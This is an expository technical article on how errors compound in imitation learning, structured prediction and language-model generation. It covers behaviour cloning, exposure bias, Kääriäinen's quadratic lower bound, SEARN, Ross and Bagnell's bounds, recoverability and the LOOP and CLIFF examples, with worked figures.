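# Lower bounds on error accumulation in imitation learning and structured prediction, and what they imply for language models

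## Imitation learning, structured prediction and text generation as one problem

Imitation learning trains a program to copy a decision-maker from records of its decisions. A program might learn to steer a car, for instance, from camera images paired with a human driver's steering angles. Structured prediction means producing an output whose parts depend on one another, such as a grammatical label for every word of a sentence. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. All these programs make a sequence of decisions, and each decision becomes part of the input to the next. After one mistake, a program that learned only from correct sequences may therefore receive inputs unlike its training data. Since the mid-2000s, theorists have studied how fast the total error can then grow with the length of the sequence.

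### A tagger that reads its own labels

One kind of part-of-speech tagger goes through a sentence from left to right and labels each word as a noun, verb, determiner and so on, using the word itself, the previous word, and the label it gave the previous word. In *The old man the boats*, where *old* is a noun and *man* is a verb, the tagger may well label *old* an adjective. After an adjective, *man* is nearly always a noun, so the first error causes the tagger to mislabel *man* as well. The next word, *the*, is a determiner after almost anything, so the labels are right again.

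*Behavioral Cloning*, a lecture by Sokolov (2018) at Heidelberg University, describes such a tagger as a decision process. The state is the previous word, its label and the current word, and the action is the label for the current word. A transition rule gives the next state, here by moving one word along and keeping the new label. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The horizon, T, is the number of steps, which for the tagger is the number of words. A rollout is a run in which the policy acts on the states that its own earlier actions produced. Every action has a cost between 0 and 1. For the tagger, a wrong label has a cost of 1 and a right one has a cost of 0, so the total cost is the number of wrong labels in the sentence.

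The expert is the policy, person or data source whose behaviour the learner should reproduce. In tagging, the expert is the human annotation, which gives the correct label for each word regardless of the labels the tagger predicted earlier.

A policy also determines how often each state occurs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write d_π for the distribution of states that policy π visits, averaged over the T steps of its rollouts. If C_π(s) is the average cost of π's action in state s, the expected total cost is

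J(π) = T · E[C_π(s)], with s drawn from d_π.

The policy affects this formula through both the cost of its actions and the states it visits. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the effect of the policy on which states it visits.

Structured prediction fits the same scheme. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, define it as a problem in which an output splits into components y₁, …, y_T and every possible output has a cost. Their program predicts the components one at a time, using the earlier ones to predict each new one. They call their classifier a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, because it runs repeatedly on inputs that its own outputs affect. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell follow them in treating structured prediction as a degenerate case of imitation learning. "Degenerate" is a fair description because an annotated sentence supplies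 the right label in every state the tagger could reach, including those that follow a mistake, whereas recordings of good driving seldom show what to do after the car has started to leave the road.

### Behaviour cloning and its blind spot

The natural way to imitate an expert is to train a policy to predict the expert's action in states the expert visited. This is behaviour cloning. If ℓ(s, π) is the loss of policy π in state s, and π* is the expert, behaviour cloning looks for the policy with the smallest

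E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π*.

What one wants is the policy with the smallest

E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π.

For the tagger, the first distribution contains only states whose previous label is correct, since the training program copies that label from the annotated sentence. At test time, the previous label is the tagger's own prediction. Supervised learning theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, note that a policy violates this assumption when it influences its own future inputs. Minimising the second expression directly is awkward because one can sample d_π only by running π, and the distribution shifts with every change to the policy. Ross and colleagues also point out that the resulting optimisation problem is non-convex even when the loss is convex.

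*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a linear predictor that learned from a person's play to map screen images in a driving game to steering angles, and then drove off the road. Small steering errors moved the car away from the middle of the road, where the images looked different and further errors were more likely. A linear predictor was rich enough for the task, and even a very large training set did not fix the failure. The error on held-out data was close to the error on the training data, but the held-out images also came from the person's driving, so they could not reveal the effect of the predictor's own errors. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces the first observation of this feedback from errors to later inputs to Pomerleau's 1989 work on autonomous driving.

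The 0-1 loss measures how well the policy did in training. It is 1 when the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise. Its average over states drawn from the expert's runs is the per-step error ε, which is the probability of a wrong action in such a state. Compounding error means that the total cost of a rollout grows faster than T times ε.

In practice, training usually minimizes the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action that occurred. Suppose the tagger gives the correct label probability p and draws its label at random from its probabilities. Its chance of error is then 1 − p, and its log loss, −ln p, is always at least that large. At p = 0.999, both are about 0.001. At p = 0.5, the chance of error is 0.5 and the log loss is 0.69. At p = 0.000001, the chance of error is just under 1, but the log loss is 13.8. A small average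 log loss therefore guarantees a small ε, though again only in the expert's states.

### From labels to tokens

If the tagger predicts tokens instead of labels, it becomes a language model. Arora, El Asri and colleagues describe the correspondence in detail in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), and later theoretical work also uses it.

| | Tagger | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Previous word, its label, current word | Prompt and all tokens so far (the prefix) |
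| Action | A label | The next token |
| Transition | Move one word along, carrying the label | Append the token to the prefix |
| Horizon T | Words in the sentence | Tokens in the output |
| Expert | The annotation | The source of the training text |

Teacher forcing, the standard training method for language models, has the model predict each token from the true preceding tokens. The loss is the sum of −log π(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where x is the prompt and a₁, a₂, … are the tokens of the training text. With the prefix as the state and the token as the action, this is term for term the behaviour cloning objective with log loss. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence, so minimising this loss also maximises the probability of the full training sequences. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bases its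 analysis of length on this sequence-level view.

When the model generates text, it conditions on its own earlier tokens instead of the true prefix. This mismatch with training is called exposure bias. Strictly speaking, the policy is the model together with its decoding rule, so always choosing the most probable token and sampling at random from the same model are different policies that visit different prefixes.

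The analogy with the tagger is imperfect because a wrong token stays in the prefix, whereas a wrong label drops out of the tagger's state after one step. Once the model writes a token that the expert would never have written, the expert could not have produced any later prefix. The text that follows is not necessarily worse, since the model may continue sensibly or even correct itself.

Researchers apply the same scheme to current systems, though the unit is not always the token. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, train small models to operate a web browser, starting with behaviour cloning on a stronger model's runs. Their steps are browser commands, the state includes the current web page, and the transition is the site's response. *Projected Distillation* (2026) allows an action to span several tokens but counts decisions by token position, so its horizon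 is a token budget. A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of step it refers to.

### What the mapping leaves open

The expert is easy to identify for a tagger and much harder to identify for a language model. Foster, Block and Misra let the expert be any probability distribution over sequences given a prompt, so it can represent everyone who wrote the text on the web, taken together. However, the data give little evidence of how this expert would continue a strange prefix that no person ever wrote. In supervised fine-tuning, where developers train a model on example answers, the expert is whoever supplied the answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes that stage as teacher forcing on external responses. In the browser experiments of Ishmam and Marino, the expert is another model, but they keep only the runs in which it completed the task, which makes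 it look more capable than it is. Arora, El Asri and their co-authors needed an expert whose probabilities they could look up for any prefix, so they used a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as a stand-in.

Few prompts have only one correct continuation, whereas every word in the annotated sentence has one correct label. *RASFT* (2026), which concerns training on worked solutions, notes that an expert's solution is only one possible path to the answer. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, object that ordinary fine-tuning treats the expert's token as the sole target and so suppresses valid alternatives. Having several correct continuations also complicates the definition of error. Suppose the expert writes *big* half the time and *large* the other half. A model that matches these probabilities exactly will still disagree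 with the expert's actual choice half the time, and its log loss at that point is ln 2, about 0.69, so a perfect imitator scores badly on both measures. Arora and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the expert's own log loss, so that the expert scores zero. The amount subtracted is the same for every model, so it does not change which model training selects.

It is still unclear what counts as a mistake. When Ishmam and Marino had the stronger model rewrite a small model's failed steps, the tokens of the browser command that repaired the failure accounted for only a few percent of the training loss, and most of the loss came from the wording of the reasoning around it. A token-level loss can therefore come mostly from text that causes the user no problems, even when a wrong command makes the step fail.

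### Three measures of failure

Suppose all the same that mistakes are well defined, and that each token is wrong with probability ε independently of the others. Take T = 100 and ε = 0.001. The chance of an output with no mistake is

(1 − ε)^T = 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

and the expected number of mistakes is Tε = 0.1. With T = 1,000 the chance of a flawless output falls to about 0.37 while the expected number of mistakes rises to 1. Nothing has compounded in either case, since the error rate is one in a thousand throughout. It is the first quantity that appears in the argument that language models' errors grow exponentially.

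Without independence, the chance of a flawless output is an even poorer guide to the expected number of mistakes. Until its first mistake, a tagger passes through exactly the states that the correct labels produce, so the chance of a flawless sentence depends only on how the tagger behaves in those states. That chance is at least 1 − Tε, or 0.9 in the example, however the errors depend on one another. The expected number of mistakes also depends on what happens after the first mistake. If one output in ten went wrong at the first token and every later token in it were wrong too, the average would be 10 mistakes per output instead of 0.1, which is the quadratic figure T²ε.

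The loss in overall quality is a third measure, separate from these two numbers. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) scores the whole output between 0 and 1, for instance by the coherence of a text or the correctness of a proof or program. The loss in quality is the expert's average score minus the model's. If the expert has exactly one answer to each prompt, an output without mistakes is the expert's output, so the loss cannot exceed the chance of at least one mistake, which is about 0.095 in the independent example. A single wrong sign can make a proof worthless, but the loss may be much smaller than this bound when mistakes barely affect quality, as with odd adjectives in an essay.

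The reward scale also affects how theorems compare. Foster and colleagues distinguish tasks that give a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total can reach T, from tasks whose total reward has a fixed bound, such as a single point for a correct final answer. A loss that grows in proportion to T on the first scale can be constant on the second.

### Three kinds of lower bound

An upper bound guarantees that the error will not exceed some amount. A lower bound shows that a guarantee of this kind cannot be tightened past a certain point. Theorists use "lower bound" for claims of very different strength.

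The weakest kind of lower bound is a bad case for one analysis. If an analysis bounds a policy's total cost from its per-step error ε alone, one can show that the bound is the best possible by constructing a decision process and a policy with error ε whose cost reaches it. Ross and Bagnell did this with a three-state process. Such an example does not show that training would select the bad policy, only that it could. Sokolov remarks of a similar case that behaviour cloning could have found the policy, since its error in the expert's states is small. When Bagnell writes that "the best we can hope for" is on the order of T²ε mistakes, he is referring to the best possible guarantee, and a particular policy with the same ε may do far better.

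A bad case for one algorithm is a problem on which a particular training method performs badly when given n of the expert's runs. Foster, Block and Misra place the known quadratic lower bound for behaviour cloning with 0-1 loss in this class. The bound does not rule out that another method, perhaps one that differs only in its loss function, could do better with the same runs.

A minimax lower bound is a level of error that every learning method must meet or exceed on at least one problem in a stated class, and that problem can depend on the method. For any single problem, a trivial method can ignore the data and always return the right policy, so the proof needs at least two problems that a learner cannot reliably tell apart from the data. Foster and his co-authors give an example with two states, two actions and two candidate experts. For any method, even one that can question the expert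 during training, some choice of expert and reward makes the expected shortfall at least a constant times T/n, a bound that grows linearly with T rather than quadratically.

Rohatgi and colleagues also consider running time, which minimax bounds ignore. The data may contain enough information to keep error from growing even if every method that could extract it is too slow to be practical. A lower bound for all fast methods is stronger than one for a single algorithm but weaker than a minimax bound, and collecting more data of the same kind might not remove the limit.

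## Kääriäinen's lower bound for predicting a sequence one label at a time

Five years before Ross and Bagnell published their three-state process, Matti Kääriäinen of the University of Helsinki had a quadratic lower bound for taggers that take their own earlier labels as input. He framed it as a limit on learning reductions, an approach several researchers were pursuing at the time.

### Learning reductions and their limits

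*Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) describes a learning reduction as a way to break a complex problem into simpler subproblems whose solutions together solve the original. For instance, one can sort photographs into ten kinds of animal by training ten yes-or-no classifiers, one per animal, and choosing the animal whose classifier is most confident. Any better method for answering yes-or-no questions then improves the sorting.

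*Lower Bounds for Learning Reductions*, a mid-2005 post on machine-learning researcher John Langford's blog, explains that the usual guarantee for a reduction is that regret r on the subproblems implies regret of at most f(r) on the original problem. Regret is loss beyond the best achievable. A lower bound shows that for every reduction, there is some problem, and some learning algorithm for its subproblems, for which regret r on the subproblems leads to regret of at least f(r) on the original problem. Both kinds of bound can also be stated in terms of error rates instead of regret, as Kääriäinen's is.

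An earlier post on the same blog, *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?* (2005), shows why "for every reduction" needs some restriction. One reduction trains a separate classifier for each position, and each classifier reads the whole input. If their average error rate is e, the expected number of wrong labels (the Hamming loss) is Te, because expectations add even when the errors depend on one another. No quadratic lower bound can therefore cover all reductions. The more usual design predicts each label from its own input and the neighbouring labels. Langford wrote that an average error rate of e can easily mean a loss of order eT² for that design, and that Kääriäinen had convinced him that nobody can improve on this. One factor of T counts the positions where an error can start, and the other counts the positions to which it can spread.

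A commenter under the same post, addressed in the replies as Hal and presumably Daumé, gave an example that favours the second design. Each input contains exactly one marker, A1 or A2, which determines whether all the output labels come from a first alphabet or a second. A predictor that sees the neighbouring label just has to stay in the same alphabet. A separate classifier for a distant position must learn to combine its own input with the presence of a marker anywhere in the sequence, which takes many more features. Langford replied that some learning algorithms can cope with any number of features. In this example, a left-to-right predictor that slips into the wrong alphabet may also stay there to the end, a drawback the discussion left out.

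### A theorem without a paper

Kääriäinen presented the result in a talk, "Lower bounds for reductions", at TTI-Chicago's *Atomic Learning Workshop* (2006), a March meeting on systems that combine many simple predictors. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Matti Kääriäinen*, lists no paper with that title, so the result is known through other people's texts.

The closest thing to an original source is a reply beneath Langford's post on modularity. Kääriäinen probably wrote it, since the preceding comment invites "Matti" to explain. The reply gives an exact formula and says that the proof includes a problem on which "it is impossible to do any better" if the predictor must label each item using only that item's input and the previous predicted label. *Lower Bounds for Learning Reductions* calls the result "partially worked out" and limits it to reductions that use the structure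 to carry single bits. Daumé and colleagues stated it as a theorem in 2009, citing the talk but giving no proof. Ross and colleagues put the formula in a footnote, where most later readers probably came across it. Sokolov derives it in full in the Heidelberg lecture.

### The expected number of mistakes

Daumé and colleagues assert only that a suitable distribution exists, but a very simple one is enough. Each label is 0 or 1, the inputs carry no information about the labels, and the classifier receives a starting label y₀. Each true label differs from the one before it with probability ε < 1/2 and otherwise repeats it.

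Given the true previous label, the best prediction is to copy it, which is wrong with probability ε. This is the per-step error in training, and more data will not reduce it. At test time the classifier copies its own previous label instead, so it outputs y₀ at every position. Its label is wrong whenever the true sequence has changed an odd number of times since the start. At each step the true label changes with probability ε, which makes a right prediction wrong or a wrong one right. The prediction's correctness therefore follows a two-state Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, with the same probability of switching from either state.

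Write pₜ for the probability that label t is wrong, with p₀ = 0. A label is wrong if the previous one was wrong and the status stayed put, or if the previous one was right and the status flipped:

pₜ = (1 − ε)pₜ₋₁ + ε(1 − pₜ₋₁) = ε + (1 − 2ε)pₜ₋₁.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives pₜ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(pₜ₋₁ − ½). The distance from ½ shrinks by the same factor at every step, and since it starts at −½,

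pₜ = ½[1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ].

The expected number of mistakes is the sum of these probabilities from t = 1 to T. The powers of 1 − 2ε form a geometric series, and the result is

E = T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

When εT is small, (1 − 2ε)ᵗ is close to 1 − 2εt, so pₜ is close to εt. Adding up εt over the sequence gives

E ≈ εT(T + 1)/2.

The result also follows without algebra. About εT errors start in the sequence and each lasts until the end, so each covers half the sequence on average.

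Sokolov reaches the same formula by taking powers of the chain's transition matrix, but assumes that the true labels are all identical and that the classifier contradicts the previous label with probability ε. A classifier that always copied the previous label would then make no mistakes, so the example shows only how badly a classifier with error ε may do. This conclusion is weaker than the one from the noisy sequence, where the classifier is already the best possible.

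### Where the quadratic growth stops

The table compares the count with true previous labels, Tε, with the count when the classifier reads its own.

| ε | T | True previous labels | Own previous labels | εT(T + 1)/2 | T/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 5.05 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 50,005 | 5,000 |
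| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 5,005 | 500 |

At T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a flawless sequence is about 0.905, the same as for independent errors. But sequences with any errors contain about 50 wrong labels on average, whereas with independent errors they would nearly always contain just one.

The share of labels that are wrong depends almost entirely on the product εT, and it is between 28% and 29% in both rows of the table where εT is 1. While εT is well below 1, doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. At ε = 0.001, they rise from 4.7 at T = 100 to 17.7 at T = 200. Growth at this rate cannot continue, since a sequence of T labels cannot contain more than T mistakes, and between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000 the count rises by a factor of only 2.7, from 284 to 755. After several multiples of 1/ε steps, the classifier's label is unrelated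 to the true one and is wrong half the time. From then on, the count grows by half a mistake per step and stays about 1/(4ε) below T/2.

Daumé and colleagues write that the formula is approximately T/2 "for small ε or large T". The small-ε case is a slip, because with T fixed, the count goes to zero as ε does. T/2 is a good approximation only when εT is large. Ross and colleagues correctly state that the formula never exceeds T²ε and is of that order for small ε. Its value there is about T²ε/2, so the example confirms the order of their upper bound but leaves a factor of two in the constant.

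### Changing one feature at a time

The example combines three features that contribute unequally: a classifier that relies on the previous label, inputs that provide no independent evidence, and a chance of recovery as small as the chance of error.

If the classifier kept its error rate of 0.001 without relying on the previous label, it would make 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps instead of 4.7. But it would need another source of information, and the example has none. Separate classifiers for each position would also have to guess y₀ at every position. Their average error rate would be 0.047, so Langford's guarantee of at most Te mistakes would again give 4.7. The guarantee holds, but its e is the error rate of classifiers that never see a true label, and it can be far larger than ε. Comparing Te with eT² as if e were the same in both makes separate classifiers look better than they may be.

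A small change to the example shows that the restriction itself causes mistakes. Suppose the first input, x₁, contains all the true labels and the other inputs are empty. A classifier that reads the whole input makes no mistakes. The left-to-right classifier reads x₁ when it predicts the first label and gets that label right, but it can pass on only that label, so it still makes about 4.6 mistakes in 100 steps. This is the sense in which the bound concerns structure that carries "single bits".

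A commenter under Langford's post on modularity pointed out that exact inference in a hidden Markov model, a standard probabilistic model of sequences, passes on a probability for each possible previous label instead of a single label. New evidence can then easily override an uncertain label. Langford answered that the model's probability tables are nearly always somewhat wrong in practice, and that those errors accumulate too. In Kääriäinen's setting with empty inputs, passing on probabilities would make no difference, because there is no new evidence to override a label.

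Evidence in the input changes the expected number of errors much more. Suppose each input reveals its own true label with probability 0.1 and is otherwise empty, and adjust the label noise to keep the per-step error at 0.001. A wrong label now persists for about ten steps on average, and the expected number of errors at T = 100 falls from 4.7 to 0.9. At ε = 0.01 it falls from 28.7 to 7.7. After the first few dozen steps, it grows linearly in T. The second *the* in *The old man the boats* gave the tagger evidence of this kind.

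Of these features, the last matters least, at least while the sequence is short. Sokolov says of this example that the learner cannot recover once it has made an error. It can, with probability ε at each step, but it seldom does in a sequence much shorter than 1/ε. If recovery were impossible, so that the first mistake made all later labels wrong, the expected number of wrong labels at T = 100 would rise only from 4.7 to 4.9 for ε = 0.001, and from 28.7 to 37.2 for ε = 0.01. The small-ε formula is the same with or without recovery, but recovery lowers the ceiling from T to T/2. The figure of T/2 depends partly on there being only two labels, so that a second change always cancels the first. With many labels, a second change usually leads to another wrong label.

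*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a construction without recovery in a proof about language models that work through a problem in steps. The state carries an error flag that never clears once a step has gone wrong, and errors occur independently at each step. The final output is wrong exactly when at least one step was wrong, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^T, at most Tε. The number of wrong intermediate steps still grows quadratically at first, but a measure based only on the final answer does not count them.

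So quadratic growth requires that errors pass from label to label and that nothing corrects them for a number of steps comparable to the sequence's length. The assumption that recovery is exactly as rare as error only simplifies the algebra.

### SEARN and the tasks of the time

Daumé and colleagues used Kääriäinen's theorem to explain what was wrong with the maximum entropy Markov model, a popular tagger. This model predicts each label from the previous few and is trained as if those labels were correct. They proposed an alternative, SEARN (from "search" and "learn"), which was the main structured-prediction method to come out of the work on reductions in those years.

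SEARN begins with a policy that has access to the training answers. When the loss is the number of wrong labels, this policy gives the correct next label, whatever came before. In each round, SEARN runs its current policy on the training sentences. At every state the policy reaches, SEARN tries each possible action, lets the current policy finish the sequence, and records how much higher the loss is than with the best action. It trains a new classifier on these costs. The next policy uses the new classifier with a small probability β at each decision and the old policy otherwise. After enough rounds, the original policy has almost no influence and SEARN discards it. With logistic regression as the classifier and wrong labels as the loss, the first round is identical to training a maximum entropy Markov model. In later rounds, the classifier also trains on states reached through earlier classifiers'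 mistakes.

The accompanying theorem bounds the loss of the final policy by

L(π) + 2Tℓ ln T + (1 + ln T)c/T,

where L(π) is the loss of the initial policy, ℓ is the average loss of the classifiers on the examples SEARN generated, and c is the expected loss of the worst possible output. Apart from the logarithm, the dependence on T in the middle term is linear. The bound is loose for short sequences, though. When the loss counts wrong labels, c equals T, and the last term alone is 5.6 mistakes at T = 100, more than the 4.7 in Kääriäinen's example. With L(π) = 0 and ℓ = 0.001, the whole bound at T = 1,000 is about 22 mistakes, against 284. The theorem also calls for 2T³ ln T rounds, some nine million at T = 100. Daumé and colleagues call their settings pessimistic, and in practice they chose β and the stopping point on held-out data.

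This is consistent with the lower bound, because SEARN measures ℓ in states that its own policies produce, whereas ε refers to states with true previous labels. ℓ could not be small on the noisy sequence with empty inputs, because no method can predict changes that don't affect the input. SEARN can help only where the classifier can detect or offset its earlier mistakes.

In real tagging tasks, the input usually gives evidence about each label. In experiments by Daumé and colleagues, plain logistic regression got 90.4% of the labels right when it marked both parts of speech and phrases in English sentences, and SEARN raised this to 97.0%. On handwritten words, with the larger training set, SEARN raised accuracy from 72.1% to 79.3%. These gains do not isolate the effect of training on one's own predictions, since SEARN also kept a beam of ten candidate sequences during its search. The handwritten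 words also averaged only eight letters, so an error could affect few later predictions. Daumé and colleagues warn against making much of the results. They call sequence labelling "a very easy problem" and write that the good scores of plain classifiers suggest that the structure matters little. This would mean that most of the evidence comes from the words and images, which Kääriäinen's example leaves out.

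How far that holds for other tasks was an open question at the 2006 workshop. According to Daumé's blog posts from that month, which include *Heuristics* (2006), one question raised there was when "local learning" is enough and when a program must learn the whole output together. *On the Need for Structure Modelling in Sequence Prediction* examines the closely related question of which sequence tasks require a model of the correlations between labels and which need only good features of the input.

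## Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound and the role of recovery

The theorem that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 does not depend on the empty inputs of Kääriäinen's sequence. It covers every decision process in which each step costs between 0 and 1, whatever its states contain. If a policy π has per-step error ε, its expected total cost satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The bound includes the term J(π*) because even the expert may incur costs, as a good driver does in heavy traffic. The cost can be something other than the number of mistakes, even something the learner never observes in training, such as the time a car spends off the road.

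### Why the bound holds

Suppose the learner and the expert start in the same state and share the same random draws, so that the same action in the same state leads both to the same next state. Let ε_t be the learner's probability of a wrong action in the state the expert reaches at step t. The average of ε₁, …, ε_T is ε, so they add up to Tε.

The two runs are identical until the learner's first mistake. A first mistake at step t therefore happens in the state the expert reaches at step t, so its probability is at most ε_t. By the union bound, the learner has made a mistake by the end of step t with probability at most ε₁ + … + ε_t.

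If it has made no mistake by then, it pays exactly what the expert pays at step t. If it has, it may be in a state that the expert never visits, where ε gives no information about its behaviour. The proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 where the expert pays nothing. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most ε₁ + … + ε_t. In the total over all steps, ε₁ appears T times, ε₂ appears T − 1 times, and ε_T appears once:

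J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε.

Sokolov assumes in his proof that the learner's error is the same at every step, but the argument needs only the sum of the errors. With equal errors, the middle expression is εT(T + 1)/2, which is the small-ε formula for Kääriäinen's example. The last inequality replaces every weight with T, which roughly doubles the bound for a policy with equal errors but doesn't change it for a policy that errs only at the first step.

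Total loss over T steps is at most T, so Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, up to a constant factor. With ε = 0.001, the two are equal at 1,000 steps. For longer runs, T is smaller, so the theorem gives only the limit that already holds for any policy.

The 0-1 loss suits an expert with one right action in each state. For experts who choose at random, as between *big* and *large*, Rajaraman and colleagues show that a bound of order T²ε also holds if ε is the average total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect imitator. If the expert uses each word half the time, it is 0.1 for a model that gives *big* a probability of 0.6 and *large* 0.4.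 The proof barely changes, because one can couple the learner's and the expert's random choices so that they differ with a probability equal to this distance.

### A process with three states

Ross and Bagnell's example has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The process starts in s₀, where a₁ leads to s₁ and a₂ leads to s₂. In s₁ and s₂, a₂ leaves the state unchanged, and a₁ in s₂ leads to s₁. The expert chooses a₁ in s₀, a₂ in s₁ and a₁ in s₂, and a wrong action has a cost of 1. The expert therefore spends one step in s₀ and the remaining T − 1 steps in s₁, and never visits s₂.

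The learner chooses a₁ in s₀ with probability 1 − εT and a₂ otherwise, and after the first step it always chooses a₂. That is correct in s₁ and wrong in s₂. In the expert's states, it can err only at the first of the T steps, so its per-step error is εT · (1/T) = ε. In its own rollouts, it slips into s₂ with probability εT, stays there, and pays 1 at every step:

J(π) = εT · T = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner makes a mistake in 10% of runs. Each of these runs has a cost of 100, so the expected cost is 10. If mistakes were as frequent in the learner's rollouts as in the expert's states, the expected cost would be Tε = 0.1. A test on held-out expert runs would show 99.9% accuracy and would not reveal the problem.

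This example attains the bound exactly, whereas Kääriäinen's left a gap of a factor of two. If the expert also incurs a cost, Ross and colleagues give the total as (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. The expert's cost applies only in runs without a slip, so the extra cost is slightly below T²ε.

The cost is so high because all of the error falls on the first step, where a mistake can do the most damage. The proof weights an error at step t by T − t + 1, the number of steps remaining including t, whereas behaviour cloning with 0-1 loss weights all steps equally. The policies below all have ε = 0.001 at T = 100, and a policy that "never returns" incurs a cost of 1 at every step from its first mistake on.

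| Where the learner can err | After a mistake | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only, with probability 0.1 | Never returns | 10 |
| Step 51 only, with probability 0.1 | Never returns | 5 |
| Every step, with probability 0.001 | Never returns | 4.9 |
| Step 100 only, with probability 0.1 | The run is over | 0.1 |
| Every step, with probability 0.001 | Returns at once | 0.1 |

The third row is the sum that Rajaraman and colleagues use to explain the theorem informally. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and adds T − t + 1 to the loss. If mistakes are permanent, spreading the errors evenly halves the loss at best. The learner must also recover from mistakes to bring the loss down to 0.1.

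The timing of the cost also matters. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts Ross and Bagnell's proof to tasks whose only cost, 0 or 1, comes at the last step. The extra cost is then at most Tε, the upper bound on the probability of making any mistake. If the three-state process had a cost of 1 for ending in s₂ and no earlier cost, the expected cost would be 0.1 instead of 10, although the learner would still end in s₂ in one run out of ten.

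### Recoverability

The proof assumes that one mistake can ruin the rest of the run. The actual damage depends partly on the task. A driver can steer back from near the edge of the road within a few seconds, but not from the bottom of a ravine.

Ross and colleagues measure this by letting the expert take over after the mistake. For a state s at some step of the run, let Q(s, a) be the expected cost from there to the end if the next action is a and the expert chooses all later ones. The recoverability u is the largest value that

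Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s))

can take, over all actions, all steps and all states the learner can reach. It is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action causes when the expert acts from then on. A small u means that the expert can put things right cheaply.

Their second theorem states that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′,

where ε′ is the average probability of a wrong action in the states of the learner's own rollouts. Ross and colleagues write ε in both theorems, and the usual name for this result is the uTε bound, but the two error rates can differ greatly.

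To prove it, let J_t be the expected cost when the learner takes the first t actions and the expert takes the rest. Then J_0 is the expert's cost and J_T is the learner's. In the runs that define J_t and J_(t−1), the learner takes the first t − 1 actions, so both runs reach step t in the same states. At step t, the learner acts in the J_t run and the expert acts in the J_(t−1) run, and the expert takes all later actions in both. The costs differ only if the learner and expert choose different actions at step t, and then by at most u. So J_t − J_(t−1) is at most u times the learner's chance of error at step t of its own rollout. Over all T steps, these differences add up to J(π) − J(π*) and the error probabilities add up to Tε′, which gives the bound.

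### A loop and a cliff

In the three-state process, the expert in s₂ chooses a₁ and is back in s₁ at the next step, so u = 1. Behaviour cloning still gives the learner an expected cost of 10, because the expert's recorded runs never include this recovery. The learner is wrong at every step in a tenth of its own rollouts, so ε′ is 0.1, a hundred times ε.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call this process LOOP and compare it with another called CLIFF. In CLIFF, a wrong action at the start puts the learner in a state that even the expert could not leave, where every later step has a cost of 1. Suppose again that the learner takes that wrong action with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the expert perfectly, even in that state, where its actions no longer matter.

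| T = 100 | LOOP | CLIFF |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slip at step 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Error in the expert's states, ε | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Error in the learner's own states, ε′ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Recoverability, u | 1 | 100 |
| uTε′ | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost | 10 | 10 |

Both learners reach the quadratic bound, but for different reasons. The learner in LOOP makes one mistake that leads to many more, each easy to repair, while the learner in CLIFF makes only one mistake and cannot recover from it.

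The remedies differ too. An expert who labelled the learner's own rollouts would soon reach s₂ and record the missing action, after which ε′ would fall. Forward training, SMILe and DAgger rely on this by training on states the learner reaches. In CLIFF, such labels come too late to help. Swamy and colleagues prove that when u is of order T, an error rate of κ in every state can lead to a total cost on the order of κT², even if the learner can query the expert. On a cliff path where a slip is possible at every step, a slip probability of 0.001 gives an expected cost of about 4.9 over 100 steps. Reducing that cost to 0.1 requires a slip probability of about 0.00002, one-fiftieth as large, and longer paths require a still smaller probability.

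### When u stays constant

If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is 1 in every process, including CLIFF, because the expert never disagrees with itself after taking over. The bound then becomes J(π) ≤ Tε′, which holds with equality because Tε′ is by definition the expected number of disagreements. The theorem is informative only when the cost measures something other than disagreement.

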